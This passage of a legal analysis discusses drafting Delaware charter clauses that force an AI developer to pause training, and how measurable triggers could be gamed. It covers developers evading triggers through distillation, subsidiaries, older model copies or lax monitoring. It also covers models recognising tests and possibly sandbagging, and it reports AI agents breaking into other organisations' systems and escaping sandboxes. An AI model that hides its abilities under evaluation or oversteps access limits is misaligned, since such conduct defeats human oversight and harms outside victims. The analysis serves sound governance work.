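The strongest existing model for a mandatory stop is the charter of a blank-check company, or SPAC. A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises money from the public, puts it in a trust account and looks for a private company to merge with. If it doesn't complete a merger in time, it must return the money.

Churchill Capital Corp II was one of them. Skillsoft, the company it later merged with, posts the form of Churchill's charter, filed in 2019. The charter gives Churchill 24 months from the closing of its public offering, or 27 if it has signed at least a letter of intent by then. If Churchill misses the deadline, it "shall" do three things: "cease all operations except for the purpose of winding up"; buy back all the public shares within ten business days, as far as it lawfully can; and then dissolve, if the board and the remaining stockholders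 approve.

Only the duty to cease operations is unconditional. The buyback depends on lawfully available funds and the dissolution depends on a vote, even though the same sentence applies "shall" to all three. A drafter who uses this model should copy the duty to cease operations.

A judge can apply the merger deadline without expert evidence, because the offering's closing date is known and the company either completed a merger within the period or did not. The extra three months are a little less firm, because a company that is running late might sign a flimsy letter of intent to get them. Until it completes a merger, the company can also take no more than $250,000 a year from the trust for running costs, apart from taxes, so a board that ignored the deadline would have little to spend.

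Even so, companies often extend these deadlines. At the end of 2023, 234 of the 267 active blank-check companies, or 87.6%, had extended at least once, according to SPACInsider's *Full-Year 2023 SPAC Review*. Among those that had already announced a merger, the share was 95.7%. Some of these extensions may not have needed a vote, since Leal, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Clauses with Claws* that the original terms often provide for automatic ones. The count also leaves out companies that had already closed. Blank-check companies announced 193 liquidations in 2023, and 43.4% of those that went public in 2021 had announced one by the end of 2023. The deadline therefore ended many companies, though usually not the ones whose stockholders wanted more time.

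Churchill's charter requires approval from holders of 65% of the common stock to change the date, and it lets public stockholders withdraw their money when the date changes. *The Extension Amendment Proposal*, a proxy statement, shows how this works through a June 2023 vote held five days before a company's deadline. Stockholders extended the date by three months and let the board add up to six more, one month at a time, without another stockholder vote. Investors withdrew about $197.7 million from a trust that had started with $234.6 million. The vote also gave the directors partial control over a date that had been fixed, which is a move from "shall" toward "may".

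The comparison has limits. A date arrives whatever the company wants, and no one has to run a test to confirm it. An AI trigger depends on a measurement, and the developer usually controls the model, the computers and much of the evidence. A blank-check company can also stop easily because it has almost no operations, and its stockholders get their money back when it does. If an AI developer stopped, its stockholders' investment would lose value.

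Leal and colleagues also found that a hard deadline changes behavior before it arrives. In their sample of 1,231 blank-check companies, the chance of a merger rose faster and faster as the date approached. The sponsors who set up these companies typically get 20% of the shares, but get nothing if no merger closes. Announcement returns were 9–11% lower for late mergers without certain protective terms. An AI developer that expects a stop would have a similar reason to rush to finish a training run.

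### Whether directors can breach the clause and pay

A company that breaks an ordinary contract usually owes damages, and sometimes paying them is cheaper than performing. Lawyers call this efficient breach. If ignoring a pause trigger also led only to damages, a developer with a very valuable model could keep training and pay them.

The ODN opinion gives this idea some support. The private equity firm Oak Hill had invested $150 million in ODN's preferred stock, and the charter let it demand its money back starting in February 2013. ODN sold three of its four lines of business and paid Oak Hill $85 million. ODN's annual revenue fell from $141 million in 2011 to $11 million in 2015. When a common stockholder sued, the directors replied that the charter had left them no choice.

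The Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that directors have no "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts". But it said they still have a choice under a binding contract, because a board may breach it and pay damages when the benefits exceed the costs. In theory, directors could even breach their duties by performing a contract that the company would have been better off breaking. Kramer Levin's *Hsu v. ODN Holding Corp. and the Rights of Unpreferred Stockholders* took this to suggest that directors may sometimes have to violate preferred stockholders' rights deliberately.

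That passage did not decide anything, since the plaintiff was not relying on efficient breach. After a trial, the court found in 2020 that the treatment of the common stockholders had been entirely fair, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Finds Controlling Investor's Cash-Accumulation Strategy*. In the Columbia Pipeline merger case, the court returned to the subject and discussed at length how directors' fiduciary duties fit with contracts and efficient breach, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Provides a Scholarly Analysis of a Comparison Between Fiduciary Duties* (2024). The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds.

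A developer's lawyer could reasonably argue from this that if directors may weigh the cost of breaking one charter promise, they may also weigh the cost of breaking "shall pause if X occurs". Delaware courts interpret charters much as they interpret contracts, and Oak Hill's right was itself a charter term.

The efficient-breach argument probably fails here, because Oak Hill was owed money, which damages can replace. Under a pause trigger, nobody is owed money, and stockholders might well profit from the forbidden training run. Their damages could then be zero, so breach would cost the company nothing and the clause would be pointless. A court would have good reason to avoid that reading. "Has no power to train" is safer still, because efficient breach is a choice about whether to keep a promise, and this wording withholds a power instead of making a promise. Directors who knowingly exceeded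 that limit would also risk a finding of disloyalty, as Noble suggested in the Volgenau case.

A drafter can weaken the clause by adding a penalty. TradingScreen's charter set 13% interest on late buyback payments, so a company that defaulted knew the price in advance. If a pause trigger required a $100 million donation to safety research for each breach, a board with a $5 billion model would be tempted to treat the donation as a fee. The clause should leave the penalty out and say:

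"Neither a payment nor a judgment that training would benefit the corporation permits covered training during a stop."

The wording "shall pause if X occurs" leaves another gap. The court in ODN said that directors' ordinary duties also govern decisions that affect whether a conditional obligation ever takes effect, such as avoiding a transaction because it would make the company's debts fall due early. An AI developer's board could likewise keep a model below the threshold, which is what the drafter wants. But it could also put off the test that would show the model had crossed the threshold, and the wording does not require the board to run that test.

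## How Delaware courts read restrictive charter terms

Every clause drafted so far depends on the phrase "covered training", which is still undefined. A developer could admit that a pause has begun but argue that its engineers' work is not covered training. A judge would then have to decide how broadly to read the phrase. Delaware judges read most charter terms as they read contracts, but they require clearer wording for some, and a pause trigger may be one of them.

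### The ordinary rules

*Salama v. Simon* (Laster, 2024) sets out the ordinary approach. The judge reads the charter as a whole, reconciles its terms if possible, and asks what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have thought the words meant. If the words have only one reasonable meaning, the judge applies it. A term is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable meanings, but not merely because the parties disagree about it.

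If both sides negotiated an ambiguous term, the judge can look at outside evidence of what they meant. If one side wrote it and offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, the judge reads it against the drafter. Laster notes that this rule applies especially strongly to stockholders' voting rights, because people who buy shares usually had no part in writing the charter.

### Rights that must be clearly expressed

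Judges read the terms of preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks, more strictly. In 1980 the English company Grand Metropolitan took over Liggett Group through an offer for its shares, followed by a merger that cashed out the remaining holders. One group of preferred stockholders received $70 a share, but Liggett's charter entitled them to $100 in "any liquidation of the assets of the Corporation". One holder argued that the takeover had the same economic effect as a liquidation.

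The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Horsey (1984), in *Rothschild Intern. Corp. v. Liggett Group*, explained that liquidation means winding up a company's affairs, whereas Liggett had kept its corporate identity. Preferences, he wrote, must be "clearly expressed and will not be presumed". He also relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, by which a company acting under one section of the DGCL does not have to meet the requirements of another section that could have produced the same result.

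An AI developer's lawyer would want to apply that reasoning to engineering. If a charter forbids one method of improving a model and the company gets the same improvement by another, the lawyer would argue that the company has obeyed the charter. This is only an analogy, because the doctrine is about sections of a statute, but the requirement of clear expression would help the argument.

The court applied a similar requirement to voting rules in 1990. Centaur Partners and its allies owned 16.53% of National Intergroup, a drug wholesaler, and wanted it to sell much of its business. They planned to enlarge the board from nine to 15 directors, which would let them elect a majority at the next annual meeting. National's charter required an 80% vote to change its rules on electing directors "or any similar provision" in the bylaws. Centaur argued that "similar" was ambiguous, so 50.1% was enough.

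In *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc.* (1990), Justice Walsh wrote that a high vote requirement must be clear and unambiguous because it lets a minority veto what the majority wants. If the requirement is unclear, majority rule applies. Quoting a 1947 decision, he said such a term must be "positive, explicit, clear and readily understandable".

National's clause passed this test. The charter and bylaw provisions were similar because they covered the same subject and imposed the same 80% requirement. Walsh also relied on National's statement to stockholders, before they approved both provisions in 1984, that the 80% vote would discourage hostile takeovers. So a court can demand clear wording and still give an everyday word like "similar" its natural meaning.

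### Six words about mergers

In 1998 Avatex, a financially weak company, created a subsidiary called Xetava and planned to merge into it. The merger would give Avatex's preferred stockholders common stock in Xetava and eliminate Avatex's charter, which contained their special protections. That charter required two-thirds of one series of preferred stock to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" of its provisions.

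In an earlier case about Warner Communications, the Court of Chancery had held that similar language without the last six words gave preferred stockholders no vote on a merger. It reasoned that the harm came from converting their shares, not from amending the charter. The court viewed the Avatex merger the same way.

In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), Chief Justice Veasey reversed the lower court and held that Avatex's preferred stockholders had a vote on a proposed merger. Avatex argued that their consent right covered only amendments to the charter of a company that survived a merger. But the right also covered consolidations, in which every existing company disappears into a new one and leaves no surviving charter to amend. Avatex's reading would therefore have given the word "consolidation" no effect, and judges avoid readings that make a word useless. The merger would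 wipe out Avatex's charter, which counted as a repeal.

In a footnote, Veasey disapproved of calling this approach "strict construction" and preferred Horsey's formula requiring clear expression. Lawyers still use the old label, and the change in wording seems to have made little difference.

Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had invested $25 million in the credit card company Juniper Financial. A Canadian bank, CIBC, later invested $145 million and took control. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, which only CIBC would provide. Juniper's charter gave the early investors a vote on actions that would "materially adversely change" their rights. It also gave them a vote before Juniper could "authorize or issue" stock that ranked above theirs.

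Juniper first considered amending the charter, but realized the early investors might block it. It then arranged to merge with its own subsidiary and rewrite the charter as part of the merger. The early investors' claim on the company's assets in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million, and their share of the equity from about 29% to 7%.

In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Vice Chancellor Noble refused to stop Juniper's merger, which was due the next day. Neither of the voting rights Benchmark relied on mentioned mergers, and Juniper had adopted its charter after the Avatex decision showed drafters how to cover them. A neighboring provision did mention mergers, which made the omission look deliberate.

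Benchmark had a stronger argument based on the word "issue". Juniper would issue the new stock after the merger, under a separate contract, so the word's plain meaning covered it. But CIBC could waive the required vote unless the waiver would diminish the early investors' "financial or economic rights", a phrase that Noble found ambiguous. He resolved the doubt against Benchmark because it was relying on a special right and had the burden of proof. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed for the same reasons.

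A vaguer catch-all would not have helped Benchmark. In a 1992 case that both opinions discuss, preferred stockholders had a vote on changes made by charter amendment "or otherwise", and the court held that this phrase did not clearly include a merger.

### Broad wording that still left a way out

The drafters of the Mary's Gone Crackers charter apparently learned from Avatex. The charter gave Series B preferred stockholders a vote on any action that "alters or changes" their rights, and mentioned mergers twice. But another section converted all preferred stock into common stock if 51% of the preferred shares, Series A and B combined, voted for it. In February 2012 the company asked only the holders who had indicated they would agree, got its 51%, and removed the preferred stock from its charter the same day.

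Parsons (2012), in *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc*, upheld both the conversion of the Series B shares and the charter amendment that followed. The conversion section was one of the terms that defined Series B's rights, so using it did not alter those rights. Series B could vote on charter amendments only while its shares were outstanding, and none were by the time of the amendment. Parsons agreed that the investor's reading made sense but thought the charter's clear language ruled it out.

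Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Law Recent Developments in 2026* (2026) describes a dispute between Aurion Biotech and an investor, Alcon Research, that the Court of Chancery decided in January 2025. Aurion needed Alcon's consent to "directly or indirectly" alter its number of authorized shares, the maximum that its charter let it issue. Aurion wanted to sell shares to the public over Alcon's objection. It carried out a reverse split, which combined existing shares into fewer shares and left more room for new ones without raising the maximum.

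Alcon called this the functional equivalent of an increase. The court held that it was not even an indirect increase, because the authorized number had not changed. The words "directly or indirectly" covered ways of changing that number, but not other ways of getting the same benefit. Similarly, a charter that forbade a company to "directly or indirectly train a frontier model" could fail to cover other ways of making a better model.

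### Whether a training stop gets the strict reading

These cases involved rights that some stockholders held against others, or a voting requirement that let a minority block the majority. A pause trigger is not a right attached to any class of stock, and none of these decisions settles how clearly a charter must state such a trigger.

A developer would rely on Walsh's opinion, which required a clear statement before a charter could displace majority rule. Management by the board is also a default rule, under section 141(a), and a training stop departs from it. The developer could add that only "express limitations" can narrow a broad corporate purpose under section 102(a)(3). It could also cite Veasey's footnote, which lists restrictive covenants among the contracts that courts have traditionally construed strictly, since a ban on a company's main activity looks much like a restrictive covenant.

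A stockholder trying to enforce the stop would answer that Veasey based the rule on section 151(a), which requires a charter to state and express the special rights of a class of stock. Section 102(b)(1), the main authority for a pause trigger, has no such requirement. A preference for one group also usually disadvantages another, so it is reasonable to require the favored group to point to clear words, but a training stop applies to every stockholder and takes away no one's vote.

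The stockholder's argument better fits the reasons for the strict rule, but a judge reluctant to shut down a large business on doubtful wording could easily accept the developer's. A drafter should assume the strict reading, because a clause clear enough for that reading would also be clear enough for the ordinary one.

The choice of rule matters most when a word is ambiguous. Suppose the charter forbids "training", and a judge decides the word could reasonably mean either pretraining alone or the later stages as well. Under the strict rule, the company could continue the later stages. Under the ordinary rules, if the founders and investors negotiated the clause, the judge would look at what they said at the time. If management wrote it alone and then sold shares to the public, the judge might read it against management and stop the later stages too.

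A court is less certain to read the clause against management, because Veasey reserved that approach for a "hopeless ambiguity" that could mislead a reasonable investor. Some investors would also prefer the training to continue, and could say they had relied on the narrower meaning.

The National Intergroup case suggests that a company adding a pause trigger by amendment could, as a precaution, give stockholders a list before the vote of the work the trigger would forbid. The list would be evidence of what they approved, but it could not replace a definition in the charter, because a judge who finds the charter's wording clear may refuse to consider other evidence.

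### Defining the forbidden training

A founder might write:

"'Covered training' means training a frontier model."

A company could get around this definition and keep improving a model in several ways. It could continue the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or with rewards (reinforcement learning). It could train a new model to imitate a stronger one (distillation), or train on material written by a model (synthetic data). It could also have someone else do the training, or do it on someone else's computers.

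| Work done during a stop | The developer's argument | What the definition needs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training ended with pretraining, and this is only adaptation | Any change to the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | This is a separate stage called post-training | Any change to the weights |
| Distillation | The new model is too small to be a frontier model | Models that learn from a covered model |
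| Synthetic-data generation | No weights change | Producing data for later training |
| A subsidiary's run | The charter binds only the parent | Companies that the parent controls |
| A run on rented computers | The cloud company operates the machines | Training on anyone's computers |
| A partner's run | The partner does the training | Supplying weights or staff |

The first two arguments are weak because both methods adjust a model's weights, which is what training means. They are still plausible enough to litigate because developers treat the stages separately, as OpenAI did in its August 2026 pause. The arguments about distillation, synthetic data and subsidiaries are much stronger. A small model that imitates a frontier model may not be a frontier model itself, a model that only generates text is not being trained, and a subsidiary is a separate corporation.

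Adding a list of methods would help, but a list that ended in "or otherwise" might not cover a technique that someone invents in 2029. It is safer to forbid any change to the weights and use the list as examples. A new technique that changes the weights would then fall within the main definition, and the judge would not have to extend the list by implication. A repaired text could read:

"A 'covered model' is (a) any model whose weights took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to produce, or would take more if the current run finished as planned, counting every run that contributed to them; or (b) any other model that learns from the outputs or internal values of a model in (a), if its own training takes more than 10²³ operations."

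"Covered training" is any computation that creates or changes the weights of a covered model, by any method and under any name. It includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. "Weights" include numbers added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

"Using a model to produce data for covered training is also covered training, and is not preparation to resume training.

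"The corporation conducts covered training if it, or an entity it controls, performs, directs or pays for that training, or knowingly supplies weights or staff for that training. It does not matter who owns or operates the computers. The corporation shall prevent every entity it controls from conducting covered training during a stop. The corporation controls an entity if it can elect at least half of the entity's directors or can block a training run."

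The two numbers are illustrative. Counting every contributing run stops a company from dividing the work into three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, each below the limit. The lower number in part (b) covers a substantial distilled model but leaves engineers free to train small research tools. Part (b) has no effect on a model that part (a) already covers, so even a very short fine-tuning run on a frontier model is forbidden. The sentence on added numbers addresses a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set.

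The sentence on data fixes a problem in the powers clause proposed earlier, which lets the company "prepare to resume training" during a stop. The company could have its models write training material for months and call this preparation. As with the conversion at Mary's Gone Crackers, it could point to another part of the charter that allowed this. The new sentence prohibits this but still lets the company collect material written by people.

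Whether the restriction applies also depends on why the company produced the data, and the company might say it was for testing. A stricter version would bar the company from ever doing covered training on any data that its models produced during a stop. A judge could check compliance against dates in the company's records, but the rule would also keep ordinary customer conversations out of that training.

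Even the repaired definition does not cover every way to improve an AI system. A company could still give a model better instructions, more tools or more time to work on each problem without changing its weights. These improvements can be large, but forbidding them would stop ordinary work on existing products and make the clause harder to defend as a narrow limit on the board.

The definition also forbids some useful work. A company could not fine-tune a released model to remove a dangerous behavior unless the charter contained an express exception. It would also have to suspend any service that lets customers fine-tune its covered models, because it would be supplying the weights. The definition does not cover supplying code, because many developers publish software that anyone can use for training.

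The parent's charter can require the parent to control its subsidiaries, but it cannot remove powers that a subsidiary has under its own charter. The subsidiary's charter should therefore contain the same article. An independent partner that already has a copy of the weights is harder to stop, because the developer's charter does not bind it. The developer would need to include a matching stop clause in the license before handing over the weights.

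## Choosing a fact that can be measured

The definition of covered training settles what has to stop, but the charter also needs a fact that triggers the stop. A drafter has five main candidates: the computation spent on training, a model's score on a named test, how well a model predicts text, a serious incident, and a developer's failure to show that its safeguards are adequate. They differ in who holds the evidence, how easily a company that wants to keep training can influence it, and whether two honest experts with the same records would reach the same answer.

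### Training compute

Engineers can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so training 500 billion weights on 20 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Engineers can check the estimate afterwards against the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The developer has these records, and a cloud company that rented out the chips has its own. Honest experts might disagree a little about how busy the chips were, but that matters only if the run is close to the threshold.

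Two laws now in force set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as publishing safety information, but neither law requires the developer to stop.

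California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high for a charter. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, often far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. The definition of a covered model proposed earlier uses 10²⁶ as an illustration, so it might miss them. It adds up every run that contributed to a model, which would bring some of them above the threshold, but 10²⁵ would be safer.

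A lower compute threshold will also become outdated. If algorithms kept improving at Anthropic's estimate of 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. A company could fall below the threshold without trying to. Compute is also a poor measure of danger, since a large training run can produce a harmless model. It works better for deciding which models need a test than for deciding when training must stop.

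### Scores on a named test

A test of a dangerous ability comes closer to what worries the founders. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the results of a test in which it told AI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 attempts that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in.

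Nobody disputes those counts, but a company's lawyer could challenge the test conditions. AISI had disabled the safeguards against hacking requests, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges that the results therefore do not reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An unrelated infrastructure problem also ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that attempt as a failure would make the score 11 out of 12, which would not affect the outcome here, but in a close case the same choice could decide whether training stops.

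The choice of test matters even more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on one set of hacking challenges was 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. On another test it averaged 59%. If a charter stopped training at "50% on hacking tests", each side could cite a figure from this paper to support its case. The model also did better on Hard than on Medium, so a drafter can't rely on the difficulty labels. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench. A test can't distinguish a model with a perfect score from a stronger one, so the drafter has to decide whether the charter should follow the test's next version.

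A developer can also influence a score without cheating, because it usually chooses which copy of a model the testers receive. On an earlier AISI network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer copy succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A company that sent the older copy would have stayed under 50%. The score can also depend on how many tokens, or text fragments, the model is allowed to use. AISI plots progress on that network against tokens used, and for some models it ran more attempts to 10 million tokens than to 100 million. If a clause doesn't set a token budget, the company can argue for the smaller one.

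The model itself may behave differently in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test could hold back, but it can't fake a break-in, so a high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. Recognizing a test is a bigger problem when the test measures how a model chooses to behave, since the model could behave well only while someone is watching. A demonstrated ability should therefore trigger a pause, but a low score shouldn't count as proof that a model is safe.

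### When a model succeeds in 23 of 40 attempts

Suppose a charter requires a company to stop covered training when a model "has a 50% success rate on the Harbor test", a hypothetical hacking test. An evaluator runs 40 attempts, and the model succeeds in 23 of them, or 57.5%. A stockholder demands a stop, but the company replies that the model was lucky and its true success rate is below 50%.

The company has a point, because 40 attempts are only a sample of what the model would do over thousands. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 23 successes in 40, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval from 42.2% to 71.5%. If the clause refers to the observed rate (the point estimate), training stops, because 57.5% is above 50%. If it requires confidence that the true rate is above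 50%, training continues, because the interval's lower bound is below 50%.

With 40 attempts, the lower bound clears 50% only at 27 successes, so any result from 20 to 26 stops training under the point estimate but allows it under the lower bound. A model whose true rate is 45% would still reach 20 successes about three times in ten, so the point estimate would sometimes stop training on a model that is below the threshold. The lower bound would usually allow training to continue on a model whose true rate is 60%, because that model would reach 27 successes only about one time in five.

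A judge might well take "success rate" to mean the observed rate, as most people would. But a judge who found the phrase ambiguous and read the charter strictly would interpret it in the company's favor.

More attempts would narrow the gap. At the same 57.5% rate, 115 successes in 200 attempts give an interval from 50.6% to 64.1%, and training stops under both readings. At Zero Energy's median cost, 200 attempts would cost about $34,000 in model usage, trivial next to a training run. A company that hoped to keep training would have no reason to pay for the extra attempts, so the clause has to set the number of attempts.

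The settings can change the result by more than the statistics do. The table gives invented results for one model.

| Test settings | Successes in 40 | 95% interval | Stop on the point estimate? | Stop on the lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tools, safeguards off, 100 million tokens | 23 (57.5%) | 42–71% | Yes | No |
| Same, but only 10 million tokens | 14 (35%) | 22–50% | No | No |
| Same as the first row, but safeguards on | 4 (10%) | 4–23% | No | No |
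| Same as the first row, but three tries per attempt | 37 (92.5%) | 80–97% | Yes | Yes |

The last row follows because a model that fails 42.5% of the time will fail three independent tries in a row only about 8% of the time. "Attempt" therefore needs a definition as much as "success" does. The model should be tested with its safeguards off, because anyone who stole the weights could remove them, and because the clause is about training a model rather than selling it.

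A drafter can replace the percentage with a count, such as "at least 20 of 40 attempts", so that the judge only has to count successes. The founders can choose the number to suit how cautious they want to be. If they want to stop a model only when its success rate is very likely above 50%, they can write 27. If they want training to continue only when the rate is very likely below 50%, they can write 14, because the interval's upper bound falls below 50% only at 13 successes or fewer.

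### Prediction loss

During pretraining, a model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If the model always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued in November that developers should use this number to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer summarized the idea by saying that companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each could promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Such a promise is close to a pause trigger with a restart condition.

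A single number that has tracked large changes in ability is an attractive trigger. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, so a founder might be tempted to write 0.70 into a charter as the point at which to pause.

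In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4, calling loss an excellent research tool but seeing three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the other two: a developer can move the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation, and a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

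The figures that oaoage reproduces make the first objection hard to answer. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 scored 149 despite a higher loss of about 0.902. A charter limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

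Two experts with the same weights, text and software should get almost exactly the same loss, but getting all three is difficult. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and oaoage notes that outsiders can therefore compare the trends but not the numbers. A charter would have to specify the text and the method, and give someone outside the company access to the model before its reinforcement learning.

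An index of general capability would capture the later training, but it brings back the problem of the 40 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a range around most scores in its index. The index scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, with a range of 151.3 to 155.1, so a limit of 154 would lead to the same argument about which number counts.

### A serious incident

Besides a date and computer logs, an incident may leave evidence with the victim, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI connected its models to the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement. By then the agents had taken more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. A stockholder could have proved much of this from Hugging Face's records.

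Two honest experts could agree on every log entry and still disagree about whether an incident was "serious", so a drafter should name a specific act instead. The choice of act also determines when the trigger fires. OpenAI's models first gained unauthorized access to the internet about two months before the company's July 21 disclosure, so a trigger based on internet access would have fired in May. A trigger based on breaking into another organization would have fired only in July, after the harm had occurred.

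A workable version might read:

"A triggering fact occurs when, during the corporation's training, testing or internal use of a model, the model runs code on another organization's computer, or takes credentials from it, without that organization's permission. It does not matter whether human error contributed."

The opening words keep a criminal customer from shutting down the company by misusing a released model. The last sentence covers cases like those at Anthropic and Meta, whose models also got into other organizations' systems after being accidentally left outside a sandbox.

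The easiest way for a company to avoid an incident trigger is not to monitor for incidents. OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations involved in the attack, and it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding a crashed service. Neither seems to have been meant to hide anything, but a company with a pause trigger in its charter would have a reason to be careless about monitoring and keeping records. The charter could require complete logs of these activities and treat a missing log as a triggering fact.

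### Failure to show adequate safeguards

A trigger based on a test score or an incident stops training only after the score is recorded or the incident occurs. A drafter can instead require training to stop unless the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. Developers sometimes show this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main advantage of this approach is that training stops by default if the board never meets or the company never runs the test.

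A trigger that depends on whether safeguards are "adequate" is hard for a court to apply. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" without having updated its framework, it used isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and extra monitoring. These safeguards might have been enough, but there was no written standard to compare them with, so honest experts could easily disagree. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. The plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would help, because it would give the outside evaluators whom the company admits access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

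A charter can make its pause trigger depend on whether a signed certificate exists, covers the model in training and is less than 90 days old. A judge can check those facts in an afternoon. Whoever signs the certificate then makes the expert judgment, so a company could look for a sympathetic signer or generic wording. The charter therefore has to specify who may sign.

### Crude facts and meaningful ones

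| Triggering fact | How to measure it | Who holds the evidence | Easiest way around it | Would two honest experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count operations | Developer and cloud company | Use better algorithms | Yes, except close to the line |
| Named test | Count successes | Developer and tester | Send an older model or use a small budget | Yes, if the clause fixes the settings |
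| Prediction loss | Run the model on fixed text | Developer | Do more reinforcement learning | Yes, with the same weights and text |
| Incident | Examine logs | Developer and any victim | Monitor less | Yes on the act, no on "serious" |
| Missing proof of safeguards | Review the evidence | Developer | Find a lenient reviewer | No on "adequate", yes on whether a certificate exists |

The facts that experts agree on most readily tend to be the weakest indicators of danger. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes danger well, but its terms are open to dispute. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A court would have to decide what counts as "many", "hardened" and "novel".

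The evidence on Astra could support either side. Constantin reports that AISI said its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. An expert for the company could answer that Zero Energy had no defenders and that GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. The standard of proof also matters. Before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it wrote that it could not rule out that level, so a clause that took effect when the company "cannot rule out" the danger would have stopped training earlier than one that required the danger to be established.

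A drafter does not have to choose between the two kinds of fact. Compute can decide when a test is due, and the test can decide whether training stops:

"A triggering fact occurs when a covered model completes the Harbor test in at least 20 of 40 attempts. The tester shall use the latest saved weights with safeguards against misuse disabled, and shall give the model the tools listed in this Article, no more than 100 million tokens per attempt and no human help. The tester shall repeat any attempt interrupted by an equipment fault and count every other attempt once."

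"A triggering fact also occurs if the corporation has no result from this test within 30 days after a covered model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or within 30 days after each later doubling."

The second paragraph deals with a board that delays the test. To apply the clause, a judge needs the dates on which training passed each compute mark, the date of each result, the number of successes and the tester's record of the settings. Experts used their judgment when they designed the Harbor test and chose the number 20, before anyone had a model to defend. But the clause covers only the danger its drafters thought to test for, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not trigger it.

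## Making a charter clause depend on outside facts

The Harbor clause stops training at 20 successes in 40 attempts, and a tester has to supply the number of successes. Section 102(d) of the DGCL lets a charter provision depend on information from outside the charter, but it does not let a drafter leave the rule itself in another document. Several natural ways of writing a pause trigger make this mistake.

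### What section 102(d) permits

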